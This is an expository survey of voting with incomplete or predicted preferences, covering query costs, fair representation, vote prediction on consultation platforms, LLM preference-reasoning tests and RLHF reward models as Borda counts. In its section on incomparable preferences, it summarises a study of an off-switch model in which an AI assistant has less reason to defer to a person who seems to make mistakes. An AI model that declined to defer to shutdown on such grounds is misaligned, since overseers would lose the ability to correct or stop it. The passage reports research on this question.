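Finding the exact Borda winner can require information about every pair. Suppose every voter ranks b directly above a, and the order is otherwise completely random. Option b wins by half a point per voter, but the options in any set that leaves out a or b appear tied. To be sure of finding such a winner, a system that doesn't use chance has to show every pair of options together in at least one set.

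With 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs. A set of ten options contains 45 pairs, so the system needs at least 11,100 different sets to cover them all. If a rule requires people to see at least three options together, every group of three must appear in some set, which takes at least about 1.4 million sets of ten.

Randomizing doesn't help much. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the system shows only a tenth of those 11,100 sets, it finds the Borda winner at most 10.1% of the time in the worst case. The true limit may be lower. For three options shown one pair at a time, their general bound allows a success rate of two-thirds after one pair and five-sixths after two, but they show that the best possible rates are one-third and one-half.

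The system can succeed half the time with two pairs by picking one option at random and comparing it with both others, which gives the first option's exact Borda score. If that score is above average, the system chooses the option. Otherwise it picks one of the other two at random. In the worst case, two options have above-average scores. The system then succeeds every time if it started with the best option, never if it started with the second best, and half the time if it started with the worst.

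These results are about finding the exact winner. In the example with b directly above a, if there are 1,000 options, b leads most of its rivals by only 0.0005 in normalised Borda score. A group that accepts an error of 0.02 can ignore a gap that small.

A Condorcet winner is much easier to find exactly. The system runs a knockout tournament by majority vote, then compares the champion with every option it hasn't met. If there is a Condorcet winner, it must win the tournament. With 1,000 options, this requires majority votes on at most 1,989 pairs.

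### Choosing a rule that people can answer

The rules rank very differently by how much people have to read than by how much they have to communicate. For 20 options, the table lists how much communication the simple protocols described earlier require and the smallest number of options each person must be able to consider together.

| Rule | Bits per voter | Options to consider together |
|---|---|---|
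| Plurality | 4.3 | 20 |
| IRV | 9.7 | 20 |
| Knockout cup | 19 | 2 |
| Borda, Copeland | 61 | 2 |

Borda needs much more information than plurality in total, but the system can collect it in small pieces from different people.

Before choosing a voting rule, the organiser should therefore estimate how many options one person can reasonably read. If everyone can read the whole list, plurality and IRV can still be used. A consultation with thousands of proposals needs a rule, such as Borda, Copeland or maximin, that works when each person judges only a small set of them. Borda still has the drawback of unlimited distortion.

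The wording of the question also matters. Suppose there are five options and each person sees four of them and picks the best two. If the system counts how often people pick each option, a voter's first through fifth choices get 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0 points. The first and second choices count equally because both are among the best two in every set that contains them. Asking for a full ranking of the same four options would let the system compute Borda scores instead.

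### Choosing several options by Borda score

A group that wants a committee or a shortlist can take the k options with the highest Borda scores, a rule called k-Borda. Zimet and colleagues tested how closely limited questioning could reproduce its results. They simulated elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and 50 seats, and averaged the results over 5,000 elections for each of two ways of generating preferences. In the first, all rankings were equally likely. In the second, voters and candidates had random positions in a square, and voters preferred candidates who were closer to them.

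The system could ask each voter for the best candidate in a set, the worst, both, or the better half. It used the averaged Borda count for candidates whose order was still unknown. Repeatedly asking for the better half was the most efficient method. It reproduced the k-Borda committee perfectly and took a total of about 130,000 units of effort, while the least efficient method needed roughly ten times as much.

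That effort is close to what full rankings require. Under Zimet and colleagues' detailed effort formula, sorting 100 candidates by repeated halving takes 1,344 units of effort per voter, or 134,400 for all 100 voters. If the formula is right, halving is therefore a low-effort way to collect rankings, but perfect accuracy apparently required almost all the information in them. The choice of 50 seats may also favour halving, because the first question asks each voter for a group the size of the committee. To answer it, the voter has to consider all 100 candidates.

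### Fair representation from partial votes

k-Borda can leave large minorities with nothing. Online consultations often want a short list of statements that represents the participants, who say only whether they agree with each statement they see. If 60% of people agree with one group of ten statements and 40% agree with another, the ten most popular statements all come from the first group.

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *Representation with incomplete votes*, look for sets that avoid this. Their fairness condition is an approximate form of extended justified representation. The exact form is like the earlier standard for ten-seat committees, except that a group qualifies only if its members agree on as many options as the number of seats it deserves. If 300 of 1,000 people all agree with the same three statements, at least one of those people must agree with three or more of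 the ten chosen. The approximate form requires a slightly larger group, for example 330 people instead of 300.

To check this condition, the system needs to know which approvals come from the same people. Suppose a group must choose two of the statements x, y and z, and half the population agrees with each. There are three possibilities:

| Half the voters agree with | The other half agree with | Unfair choice |
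|---|---|---|
| x and y | z | x and y |
| x and z | y | x and z |
| y and z | x | y and z |

If each person votes on only one statement, the votes look the same in all three cases, and every choice is unfair in one of them. An unfair choice leaves half the population with no statement they agree with. The overlaps between the groups who agree with each statement become visible once people vote on two statements each.

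The larger the chosen set, the more statements the same people need to vote on. To check whether a set of eight statements is fair to the supporters of a ninth, the same people need to vote on all nine. If each person can judge 20 statements, the system can show each group of participants the eight chosen statements and a different 12 of the rest. With 1,000 statements in total, 83 groups are enough to check the other 992.

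This works only if the system already has a candidate set. If it had to prepare for every possible set of eight, it would need to show every group of nine statements together, which takes at least 16 quadrillion different ballots. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues prove that methods that fix all their questions in advance need an impractical amount of information. They therefore propose an adaptive method, which shows new participants the statements that look promising from earlier votes. The number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the number of statements, and it gave representative results in their tests on real data.

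*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) aims instead for diversity, measured by how many people agree with at least one chosen statement. The two goals can conflict. Suppose 91% of participants share the same views and nine other groups of 1% each have their own. Choosing one statement for the majority and one for each small group, ten in all, gives everyone a statement they agree with. But if the majority agrees on at least nine statements, extended justified representation requires that at least one person in the majority agree with nine or more of the ten chosen.

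### When the options have known positions

A system needs to ask far fewer questions if the options lie on a line and each voter approves everything within some range. In *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*, Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2025) assume that voters belong to groups, such as supporters of different parties, and that each group has its own segment of the line. The system is given the distribution of the voters' range endpoints within each group. It can ask a voter whether they approve a particular option, or whether everything they approve lies between two points.

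The method first picks a provisional committee by spreading the seats as evenly as possible along each segment, with distance measured by where voters' ranges tend to begin and end. Voters then judge the provisional members and some options between them. From their answers, the method counts everyone who might belong to an underrepresented group. If all these counts are low enough, the committee is certain to be fair. Otherwise, the method determines exactly which options each voter approves and calculates a fair committee from the complete ballots.

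A committee is fair here if, whenever a group large enough for ℓ seats agrees on an unelected option, its members together approve at least ℓ elected options. The committee always meets this standard, but the number of questions asked varies by chance. With k seats and σ groups of voters, the expected number of questions per voter is of order log(σk), regardless of the number of options.

That saving is guaranteed only for a very large electorate. With the constants in the proof, it takes about 2.5 million voters to guarantee a 95% chance that a guessed committee of ten out of 1,000 options passes the main part of the check. The guess may often pass with far fewer voters.

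In their 2026 paper, Springham and colleagues extend the method to several issues and to the stronger standard mentioned earlier, under which at least one member of the group must approve ℓ or more elected options. A typical question is whether a voter would reject every project more focused on the economy than a given one. With d issues, the expected number of questions per voter is of order d log(dk). The system no longer needs to know in advance how preferences are distributed, but it must first question a sample of voters to estimate this.

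Most of the reduction in questions comes from the assumption about voters' ranges. With two issues, at most 40 questions are enough to find everything a voter approves among 1,000 options, and at most 80 are enough for a million. For a committee of ten, the shorter check takes at most 48 questions when the distribution is known, so it guarantees a further reduction with a million options but not with 1,000.

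Springham and colleagues say it is an open question whether these ranges are realistic. A voter might accept an expensive project only if it also helps the environment, and separate limits on cost and environmental benefit can't express that condition. The system also requires every option's position on every issue before voters can answer any questions. Budget projects may have suitable measurements, such as cost, but a new comment in an online debate usually doesn't.

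## Predicting the votes that were not cast

A platform that cannot ask everyone about everything can use preference inference, which predicts the votes people did not cast from the votes they and others did cast. This gives the platform a full table of votes without asking anyone another question, but the added votes are only a model's predictions.

### How platforms fill in the table

On Polis and a similar platform, Remesh, participants vote on statements. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and most of its cells are empty. As *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out, participants also write the statements, so the number of statements tends to grow with the number of participants. Lequeu and colleagues report that Taiwan used Polis to shape its rules for Uber and taxis, and that the UN has used Remesh for peace-building.

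The table for the consultation on the future of Europe has about 238 million cells, and completing it means predicting about 265 votes for every vote cast.

Polis replaces each missing vote with the average of the votes cast on that statement. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, and 60% of those who voted on a statement agreed while 40% disagreed, everyone else gets a vote of 0.2. This leaves the statement's average unchanged, but it makes people who voted on few statements look like average participants.

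Averages work badly if the model has to predict either "agree" or "disagree" for each missing vote. A typical statement in the European consultation received about 204 votes from 54,421 participants. If 60% of those votes were in favour and the model filled in every missing vote with the majority's answer, the statement's approval would rise to 99.8%.

Latent-factor models use the fact that people who vote alike on some statements often vote alike on others. The model gives each person and each statement a list of numbers and adjusts these numbers until they fit the votes cast. To predict a vote, it multiplies the two lists term by term, adds up the results to get z, and converts z into a probability of agreement, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, if each list has one number, a person whose number is 1.5 has a 95% chance of agreeing with a statement whose number is 2, and a person whose number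 is −1 has a 12% chance.

Remesh combines latent factors with a language model, which turns the text of each statement into numbers. The system can use similarities in wording and topic as well as in votes, which helps it predict votes on new statements that few people have judged. A simpler way to use a language model is to show it one person's past votes and ask whether that person would support another statement.

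### Accurate predictions and a wrong result

Lequeu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that correctly predicts 75% of the votes hidden from it, while one statement's approval falls from 80% to 40%. Here is one way to get those figures, with ten people and four statements:

| Statement | People who agree | Agree, but predicted to disagree | Disagree, but predicted to agree | Predicted to agree |
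|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The model makes ten mistakes in 40 predictions, so it is 75% accurate. On statements 2, 3 and 4 the mistakes cancel out. On statement 1, all four mistakes are supporters predicted to reject it, so the most popular statement drops to third place and statement 2 would win an approval vote. If those four people are the youngest, the table also shows young people rejecting a statement they support.

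A model can be equally accurate for every group and still do this kind of damage. In another example from Lequeu and colleagues, one group supports one proposal and opposes another, while a second group has the opposite views. A model that predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups is equally accurate for each group, but its predictions hide their disagreement.

### Tests on fourteen consultations

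To measure these distortions, Lequeu and colleagues released four consultations from the platform Make.org, with 89,497 participants, about 1.2 million votes and 22 languages. They added seven existing datasets from Polis and three from Remesh. Participants filled only 0.4% of the table's cells in the European consultation, but 62% in a German debate on taxation. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the votes, used another 15% to choose its settings, and tested its accuracy on the last 15%.

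They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of "agree" votes and the share of "disagree" votes that the model gets right. A model that always predicts "agree" scores only 50%, even if most people do agree. In the four-statement example, balanced accuracy is 76%, so it also misses the problem. Three other measures look at the collective result:

| Measure | What it captures | Best result |
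|---|---|---|
| Approval rate hit ratio | Share of statements whose approval in the completed table is statistically plausible, given the votes cast | Never above 95% on any dataset |
| Consensus distortion | Largest error in any group's approval of a statement, averaged over statements | 21.7 percentage points |
| Community stability | Match between opinion groups before and after prediction, where 100 is identical and 0 is chance | 22.9 |

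"Plausible" here means inside a 95% confidence interval. If 60% of a statement's 204 votes are in favour, the interval runs from about 53% to 66%.

Models with similar accuracy differed widely on these measures, and none did best on all of them.

| Model | How it predicts a vote | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| SBGCL | A neural network learns from a graph linking people to statements | Most accurate, but fifth on hit ratio and community stability and sixth on consensus distortion |
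| Collaborative filtering | Uses votes by similar voters, or on statements with similar votes | Accurate, with the best community stability, but among the worst on almost everything else |
| Nearest neighbour | Copies the person's vote on the statement with the most similar text | Less accurate, with good hit ratio and consensus distortion but the worst community stability |
| Factorisation machine | Learns latent factors from votes | Lowest consensus distortion |
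| STUMP | Learns latent factors from votes and text | Slightly less accurate than SBGCL, with much less distortion |

Lequeu and colleagues consider STUMP the best compromise. They also tried a language model, Qwen3-8B, but only on three smaller datasets, because the European consultation alone would have required about 250 million predictions. Across all models and datasets, balanced accuracy explained only 5% of the variation in hit ratio and 14% of the variation in community stability.

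The measures may cause some of the distortion. The hit ratio assumes that the people who voted on a statement are a random sample of participants. If supporters are more likely to vote on it, a model that correctly allows for this could fall outside the interval. Consensus distortion is calculated on three datasets, two of which have only about six votes per statement, so a single wrong prediction can greatly change a group's apparent approval. Giving the models up to 16 votes per person instead of one improved balanced accuracy and consensus distortion but barely changed hit ratio and community stability.

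A platform that shows statements at random may not need predictions to estimate approval, because the votes cast already provide an estimate and a margin of error. Predictions are more useful when the result depends on how the same people vote on several statements, as with opinion groups and fair representation. But even the best model did poorly on community stability, the measure closest to that use.

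### Where predictions help

Predictions can add a lot to a very small sample. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers compared pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposals by the two main candidates. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), six language models learned from some of these volunteers' choices and predicted the choices of others from characteristics such as age, education and political orientation. When trained on half the volunteers, the best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 77% of the others' choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

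Each proposal's score was its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. This is close to a normalised Borda score. Win rates from a random 5% of the volunteers, or about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the win rates for all 267. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predicted choices raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

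These models are several generations old, and newer ones may predict better. They were more accurate for liberal and college-educated volunteers, so predicted votes could represent some groups better than others. In some cases a model gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the two proposals swapped places. A close match across 67 win rates doesn't guarantee that the right proposal ranks first.

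Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, test a method that corrects a model's bias with real answers:

corrected estimate = average prediction for the population + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample

Suppose a model predicts that 52% of the population and 50% of a random sample approve of a proposal, but 60% of the sample actually approve. The prediction for the sample is 10 points too low, so we add 10 points to the prediction for the population and get a corrected estimate of 62%. If predictions explain a share R² of the variation in answers, a sample of n people gives an estimate about as precise as a sample of n/(1 − R²) people would without predictions. With R² = 0.1, a sample of 1,000 people is about as precise as one of 1,111 without predictions.

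Wei and Zhu applied this to 83 questions from two large American surveys, predicting answers from characteristics such as age, education and income. On average, models trained on earlier survey answers made a sample of 1,000 respondents as informative as one of about 1,070 to 1,120. The best language models made it as informative as one of fewer than 1,030. Language models were more useful for questions with no earlier answers to learn from. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 real answers.

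The gains are modest, but the corrected estimate has a margin of error, so readers can judge how likely the result is, which they couldn't do from a prediction alone. This requires a representative sample, and the correction doesn't account for people who refuse to answer.

Predictions can also fill in votes for people who miss some of a series of decisions. Some rules for repeated voting give more weight to people who have recently lost, and absence can distort these weights. Under the Perpetual Consensus rule, each voter starts with a weight of 1, and the option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. After each decision, every voter's weight rises by 1, and the winning option's supporters split a deduction equal to the number of voters.

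Suppose one of 20 voters misses ten decisions that the other 19 all support. The absent voter's weight grows to 11, while the others' weights fall to about 0.47 each, or 9 in total, so the absent voter can return and outvote all the others combined.

In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) give each absent voter a delegate. The delegate is a small statistical model that learns from the voter's past approvals how much they value features of the options, such as cost. In simulations with 20 voters and 50 decisions, delegates kept outcomes about as fair as with full participation until voters missed more than half the decisions. The measures of fairness included how evenly influence was spread and how long anyone went without a decision they approved of. But the simulated voters followed the same kind of formula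 that the delegates used to predict them, and real people may be less predictable.

### Predicted winners and necessary winners

Even an accurate model produces only one of the completions that the votes allow. If there is a necessary winner, the prediction isn't needed. Otherwise, at least one option besides the predicted winner could still win or tie, and the prediction cannot rule that out.

In the ten-voter example, suppose a model predicts that the incomplete ballots for a and b follow the same pattern as the complete ones, and that the c voter prefers a to b. Then a wins under Borda by 15 points to 13. If each of the seven predictions independently has a 75% chance of being right, a wins alone about 77% of the time, ties 14% of the time and loses 8% of the time, so b is still a possible winner. When coin tosses decided the missing preferences instead, a won alone in 62% of completions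 and lost in 18%.

Mistakes are often correlated. If the model misjudges the b supporters as a group and they all actually put c second, and the c voter turns out to prefer b, then b wins by 14 points to 11.

A platform could therefore report what the ballots establish next to what the model predicts:

| Rule | Certain from the ballots | Predicted | What could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a wins | a wins | nothing |
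| IRV, Copeland, maximin | a wins or ties | a wins | the c voter could prefer b, which makes it a tie |
| Borda | only a and b can win | a wins by 15 to 13 | b could win by up to 3 points |

In a large consultation, the votes alone establish very little about approval among all participants. For the typical European statement, which 60% of 204 voters approved, overall approval could be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.8%. The platform would do better to also report the range of 53% to 66%, and to say that this range assumes the voters are a random sample of participants.

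### Language models and questions with no answer

An AI system that reads people's preferences also has to recognize when those preferences don't determine an answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came in matched versions, one where the preferences determined an answer and one where they didn't. All four models did much worse on the second version, and in several settings they almost never said that the answer was undetermined.

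The models often filled in missing preferences with an assumption. Suppose someone ranks four items a, b, c, d from best to worst. We can't tell from this ranking whether they prefer the pair a and d to the pair b and c, because the first pair has both the best item and the worst. The models nearly always chose the set with the best item, even when it contained one item and the other set contained 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

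GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B sometimes made the opposite error. They missed preferences that followed only from a chain of comparisons, and reported that the two items were incomparable. Adding "not enough information" as a possible answer helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer when the preferences did settle the question. Letting the models write code did not help with sets of items, because they wrote the same assumption into their programs.

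Newer models have since overtaken all four. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on a closely related skill, acting when one choice is right in every completion and asking otherwise. In one example, four people are choosing an apartment and want the one whose lowest place in anyone's ranking is as high as possible.

| Resident | Ranking of apartments |
|---|---|
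| 1 | D, C, A, B |
| 2 | D, B, A, C |
| 3 | A, C, B, D |
| 4 | B, D, A, C |

No resident ranks apartment A below third, while each of the others is someone's last choice, so the group should take A. If resident 1's preference between A and C is unknown, the system can still choose A, which is third at worst either way. If the preference between A and B is unknown, the system has to query resident 1, because if resident 1 prefers B, A drops to last place in that ranking and B becomes the best choice.

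The full test has 4,320 tasks. A third of them involve uncertainty about preferences, and the rest involve uncertainty about the group's objective or about whether any option meets its requirements.

| Model | Right decision, all tasks | Right decision, preference tasks | Errors where it should have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 95.5% | 303 of 321 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 97.9% | 244 of 367 |
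| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 90.3% | 468 of 551 |

Most of the errors were now needless interventions, such as asking about a preference that could not change the choice. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues told the models they could ask, and their preference tasks hid only one comparison. On half the tasks, Li and colleagues also tried prompts that specified the form of the answer and requested supporting evidence, such as the best choice in each completion. With these prompts, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 97.6% of the time.

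When a voting rule has a fast test for necessary winners, a system doesn't have to rely on a language model's judgment to identify them. The language model can turn what people write into partial ballots, and an ordinary program can run the test. The partial ballots could still contain mistakes, but people can check them against their own answers.

### When there is no vote to predict

All of these methods assume that voters have preferences they did not report, but some voters cannot rank certain options. *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a reader who may judge a biography and a novel by such different standards that neither is better. Someone may also be unable to choose between a fast, expensive laptop and a slow, cheap one.

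Pini and colleagues therefore separate "unknown" from "incomparable". Given two options, a voter can prefer the first, prefer the second, like them equally or find them incomparable, and an unknown pair could be any of these four. The ten-voter profile has seven unknown pairs, so it has 4⁷ = 16,384 completions instead of 128.

A voter's known answers can rule out some possible answers for the votes they did not cast. If a voter prefers a to b and finds b and c incomparable, then c cannot be better than or equal to a, because it would then also be better than b. The voter must either prefer a to c or find them incomparable.

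The group's result can contain incomparable options too. Pini and colleagues count an option as a winner if no other option beats it, and as a necessary winner if no other option beats it in any completion. Their definition allows several necessary winners, unlike Konczak and Lang's.

The distinction can change an outcome. Under IRV, Copeland's rule and maximin, the result of the ten-voter election depends on whether the c voter prefers a or b. If this voter finds them incomparable and we count only the voters with a preference, a beats b by five to four. If the system requires an answer and the voter picks at random, there is a 50% chance of a tie. A model that predicts the missing answer can create the same false tie.

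Consultation data can hide these cases. Lequeu and colleagues discarded neutral votes to make their datasets comparable, so the models had to predict "agree" or "disagree" even for people who had declined to take a side.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that forced comparisons can also mislead an AI system about the person answering. Someone who has to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently the next time, which looks like a mistake. In the paper's model, an AI assistant can act on its own or defer to a person who can switch it off. The assistant always has reason to defer to a fully rational person, but less reason to defer to someone who seems to make mistakes, especially if it is confident that it knows what they want. The paper proposes letting people say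 that they cannot choose and representing their preferences with several scores instead of one.

One reply is that a single score can handle such answers if the model allows for noise. In a standard model, which Benavoli and colleagues also describe, the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the gap between their scores and is 50% when the scores are equal. Random answers would then pull the scores of incomparable options together. Forcing a choice also stops people from skipping questions they could answer with a little thought.

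This reply works for options that are nearly equal, but not for all incomparable ones. Suppose the fast laptop is also on sale at another shop for slightly more. A buyer who cannot compare either offer with the slow laptop picks at random between the slow laptop and each offer, but always prefers the cheaper of the two offers. Giving each option a single score cannot account for these answers, because if both offers score the same as the slow laptop, they must also score the same as each other. Asking the same buyer repeatedly would reveal the pattern, but a single forced answer cannot be distinguished from a real preference.

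## Training an AI on one comparison per person

Most training from human feedback uses anonymous choices between two responses, and each person provides about one bit of information. Developers train one model on everyone's answers, so their method combines preferences much as a voting rule does, even if they don't think of it as one.

### From comparisons to rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey from the viewpoint of voting theory. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a number r. They normally use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that a person picks response y over response z:

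P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(w × r), where r is its reward and w is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.5 higher. That response becomes 1.6 times as likely as the other if w is 1, and 148 times as likely if w is 10. A small error in the rewards can therefore have a large effect on what the model writes.

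Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The trained model's probabilities still imply a reward for each response.

### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

In the ideal case, there is one prompt with a fixed list of responses, comparisons are unlimited, and the reward model can give each response any number. The model then always gives a higher reward to a response with a higher normalised Borda score. This score is the response's win rate against responses drawn at random from the list.

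The proof in Halpern and colleagues' survey is short. At the best fit, a slight change to the reward of response y cannot make the annotators' choices more probable. Calculus shows that this happens only when the formula predicts y's overall win rate correctly:

Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so the rewards must be in the same order as the Borda scores. The proof doesn't require people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

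An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training methods can act as a Borda count even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. For example, in the ten-voter completion that is worst for a, a reward model fitted to all the voters' comparisons would rank b first, although a and b tie head to head.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which this leads to a bland choice. Three equally common types of user value summaries of different lengths as follows:

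| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value. But if each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the other lengths, so it gets the highest reward. Users who prefer medium to short by 1 point choose medium 73% of the time, while users who prefer short by 3 points choose short 95% of the time. The second group's preference is three times as strong but has much less than three times the effect on the win rate.

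The rewards also depend on which responses developers choose to compare. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, the top reward moves from one response to another when a third response's share of the sample rises from 2% to 4%, although nobody's preferences have changed. This would happen even with unlimited comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues found the same problems in real survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues used the responses to estimate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the answer next to it had the highest Borda score, despite being each group's second or third choice. A modest shift in how often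 each answer appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner.

### What real training changes

In actual training, unlike the ideal case, annotators see only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the reward model has to estimate the rest. Because it scores every response with the same parameters, correcting one reward also changes others. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes a proof that, as a result, a reward model can rank two responses the wrong way round even if every annotator prefers the same one. This happens when misranking that pair improves the model's overall fit to the comparisons. No standard voting rule ranks two options against a unanimous preference in this way.

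Near-copies can also change which response ranks first, and a language model often produces the same answer in several wordings. Suppose a beats b in 55% of comparisons and c in 60%, while b beats c in 68%. On average, a wins 57.5% of its comparisons with the other two responses and b wins 56.5%. If the developers add a paraphrase of c, these figures become 58.3% and 60.3%, so b overtakes a. One remedy is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but developers then have to decide how to measure closeness.

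Some developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the ideal case, the rewards then follow Copeland's rule instead of Borda's, because a 51% majority counts the same as a 99% one.

Finally, the Bradley-Terry formula may fit the population badly. If a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, the formula requires a to beat c 69% of the time. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that cyclic majorities can't satisfy this kind of condition, and that even preferences with a consistent order may not satisfy it. The ideal reward model still produces the Borda order in such cases, but a model with limited flexibility may not.

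### Two populations behind the same 50%

When people split evenly between two responses, everyone may be indifferent and choosing at random, or half may strongly prefer one response and half the other. With one anonymous answer per person, the data looks the same in both cases.

The difference matters when a group cares about more than the average. Halpern and colleagues' survey compares a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a group that wants to avoid leaving people badly off would choose the first. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when data can separate lasting differences between people from indifference that a forced choice hides, since real populations may contain both.

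Asking each person about a second, similar pair would help distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one. Indifferent people give matching answers only about half the time, while people in the divided population nearly always repeat their choice.

### Finding the average person

Ge and colleagues prove that, for a particular model of preferences, one comparison per person can still be enough to find the response with the highest average utility. As in the latent-factor models that predict missing votes, each response has a list of d features and each person has a list of d weights. A response's utility for a person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. The model also assumes that everyone's weights, treated as a vector, have the same length, so nobody cares more in total than anyone else. The system has access to the features and can choose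 pairs of responses that differ in any direction in feature space.

With two features, such as detail and warmth, we can draw each person's preferences as an arrow on a compass. The arrow points north for someone who cares only about detail and east for someone who cares only about warmth. A comparison is a line through the compass's center, and people pick whichever end is within 90 degrees of their arrow.

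Suppose the system asks about random directions and records the direction of each response people pick. A person whose arrow points north always picks the more northerly response, so their picks would average to due north. The length of that average is 2/π, or about 0.64, times the length of their arrow, and the same factor applies to everyone. The system can collect one pick from each person, average the picks and divide by 0.64 to estimate the average arrow. That estimate gives the average utility of every response, including those nobody has compared.

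Keeping the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires at most on the order of d·log(1/δ)/ε² people. If the model is right, the system can then find a nearly best response with high probability.

The average arrow does not show how much people differ. Suppose half of one population points north and half south, while half of another points east and half west. Both populations average to zero and split 50–50 on every comparison. But if the north–south direction represents how much detail people want, a very detailed response pleases half the first population and annoys the other half, while everyone in the second is indifferent to it.

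Two comparisons per person reveal the difference:

| Population | Northeast over southwest | Northwest over southeast | Pick both northeast and northwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half north, half south | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half east, half west | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Two answers per person can reveal the whole distribution of arrows. Suppose the system asks people whether they prefer north to south, and then whether they prefer a direction 170 degrees clockwise from north to its opposite. Only people whose arrows point between 80 and 90 degrees, almost due east, answer yes to both. The system can measure the share of people in every other 10-degree slice of the compass by rotating both questions by the same angle and asking other people. A smaller overlap between the questions gives thinner slices. Ge and colleagues use a different argument to prove that two comparisons per person are enough for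 any number of features.

A single graded answer can replace the two comparisons. Each person says whether they strongly prefer one response to the other, meaning that the gap in utility exceeds a threshold that is the same for everyone. In the example, half of the north–south population strongly prefers north to south, but nobody in the east–west population does. Ge and colleagues prove that this works for almost every threshold.

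When there are two features, one exception is a threshold of 0.5, where people say yes if their arrow is within 60 degrees of the question's direction. If three equal groups point in directions 120 degrees apart, a third of people say yes to nearly every question, and that share stays the same if all three groups are turned by 60 degrees.

Estimating the whole distribution may also take far more people than estimating the average. With d features, the proven upper limit on the number of people needed to estimate how lopsided the distribution is (its third moment) grows with d² if each person answers three comparisons, but with (d + 1)¹¹ if each answers two. For ten features, these factors are 100 and about 285 billion. Ge and colleagues give no sample size for graded answers. Many preference datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak, but people may not agree on what "strong"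 means.

### When the average cannot be found

Without this kind of structure, comparisons generally can't identify the response with the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct populations that show why. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley-Terry formula of their own:

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(y) − u(z))))

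The parameter β measures how sharply choices follow utilities. At β = 5, someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. Suppose there are 100 responses and two groups of people:

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of each other response | Chance of picking a over another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |
| Average | 0.199 | 0.080 | 50% |

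Both groups are indifferent among the other 99 responses, so every comparison splits 50–50. Response a has about two and a half times the average utility of any other, but the data would look the same if a different response had that advantage. Even with unlimited comparisons, the system can only guess which response has the highest average utility.

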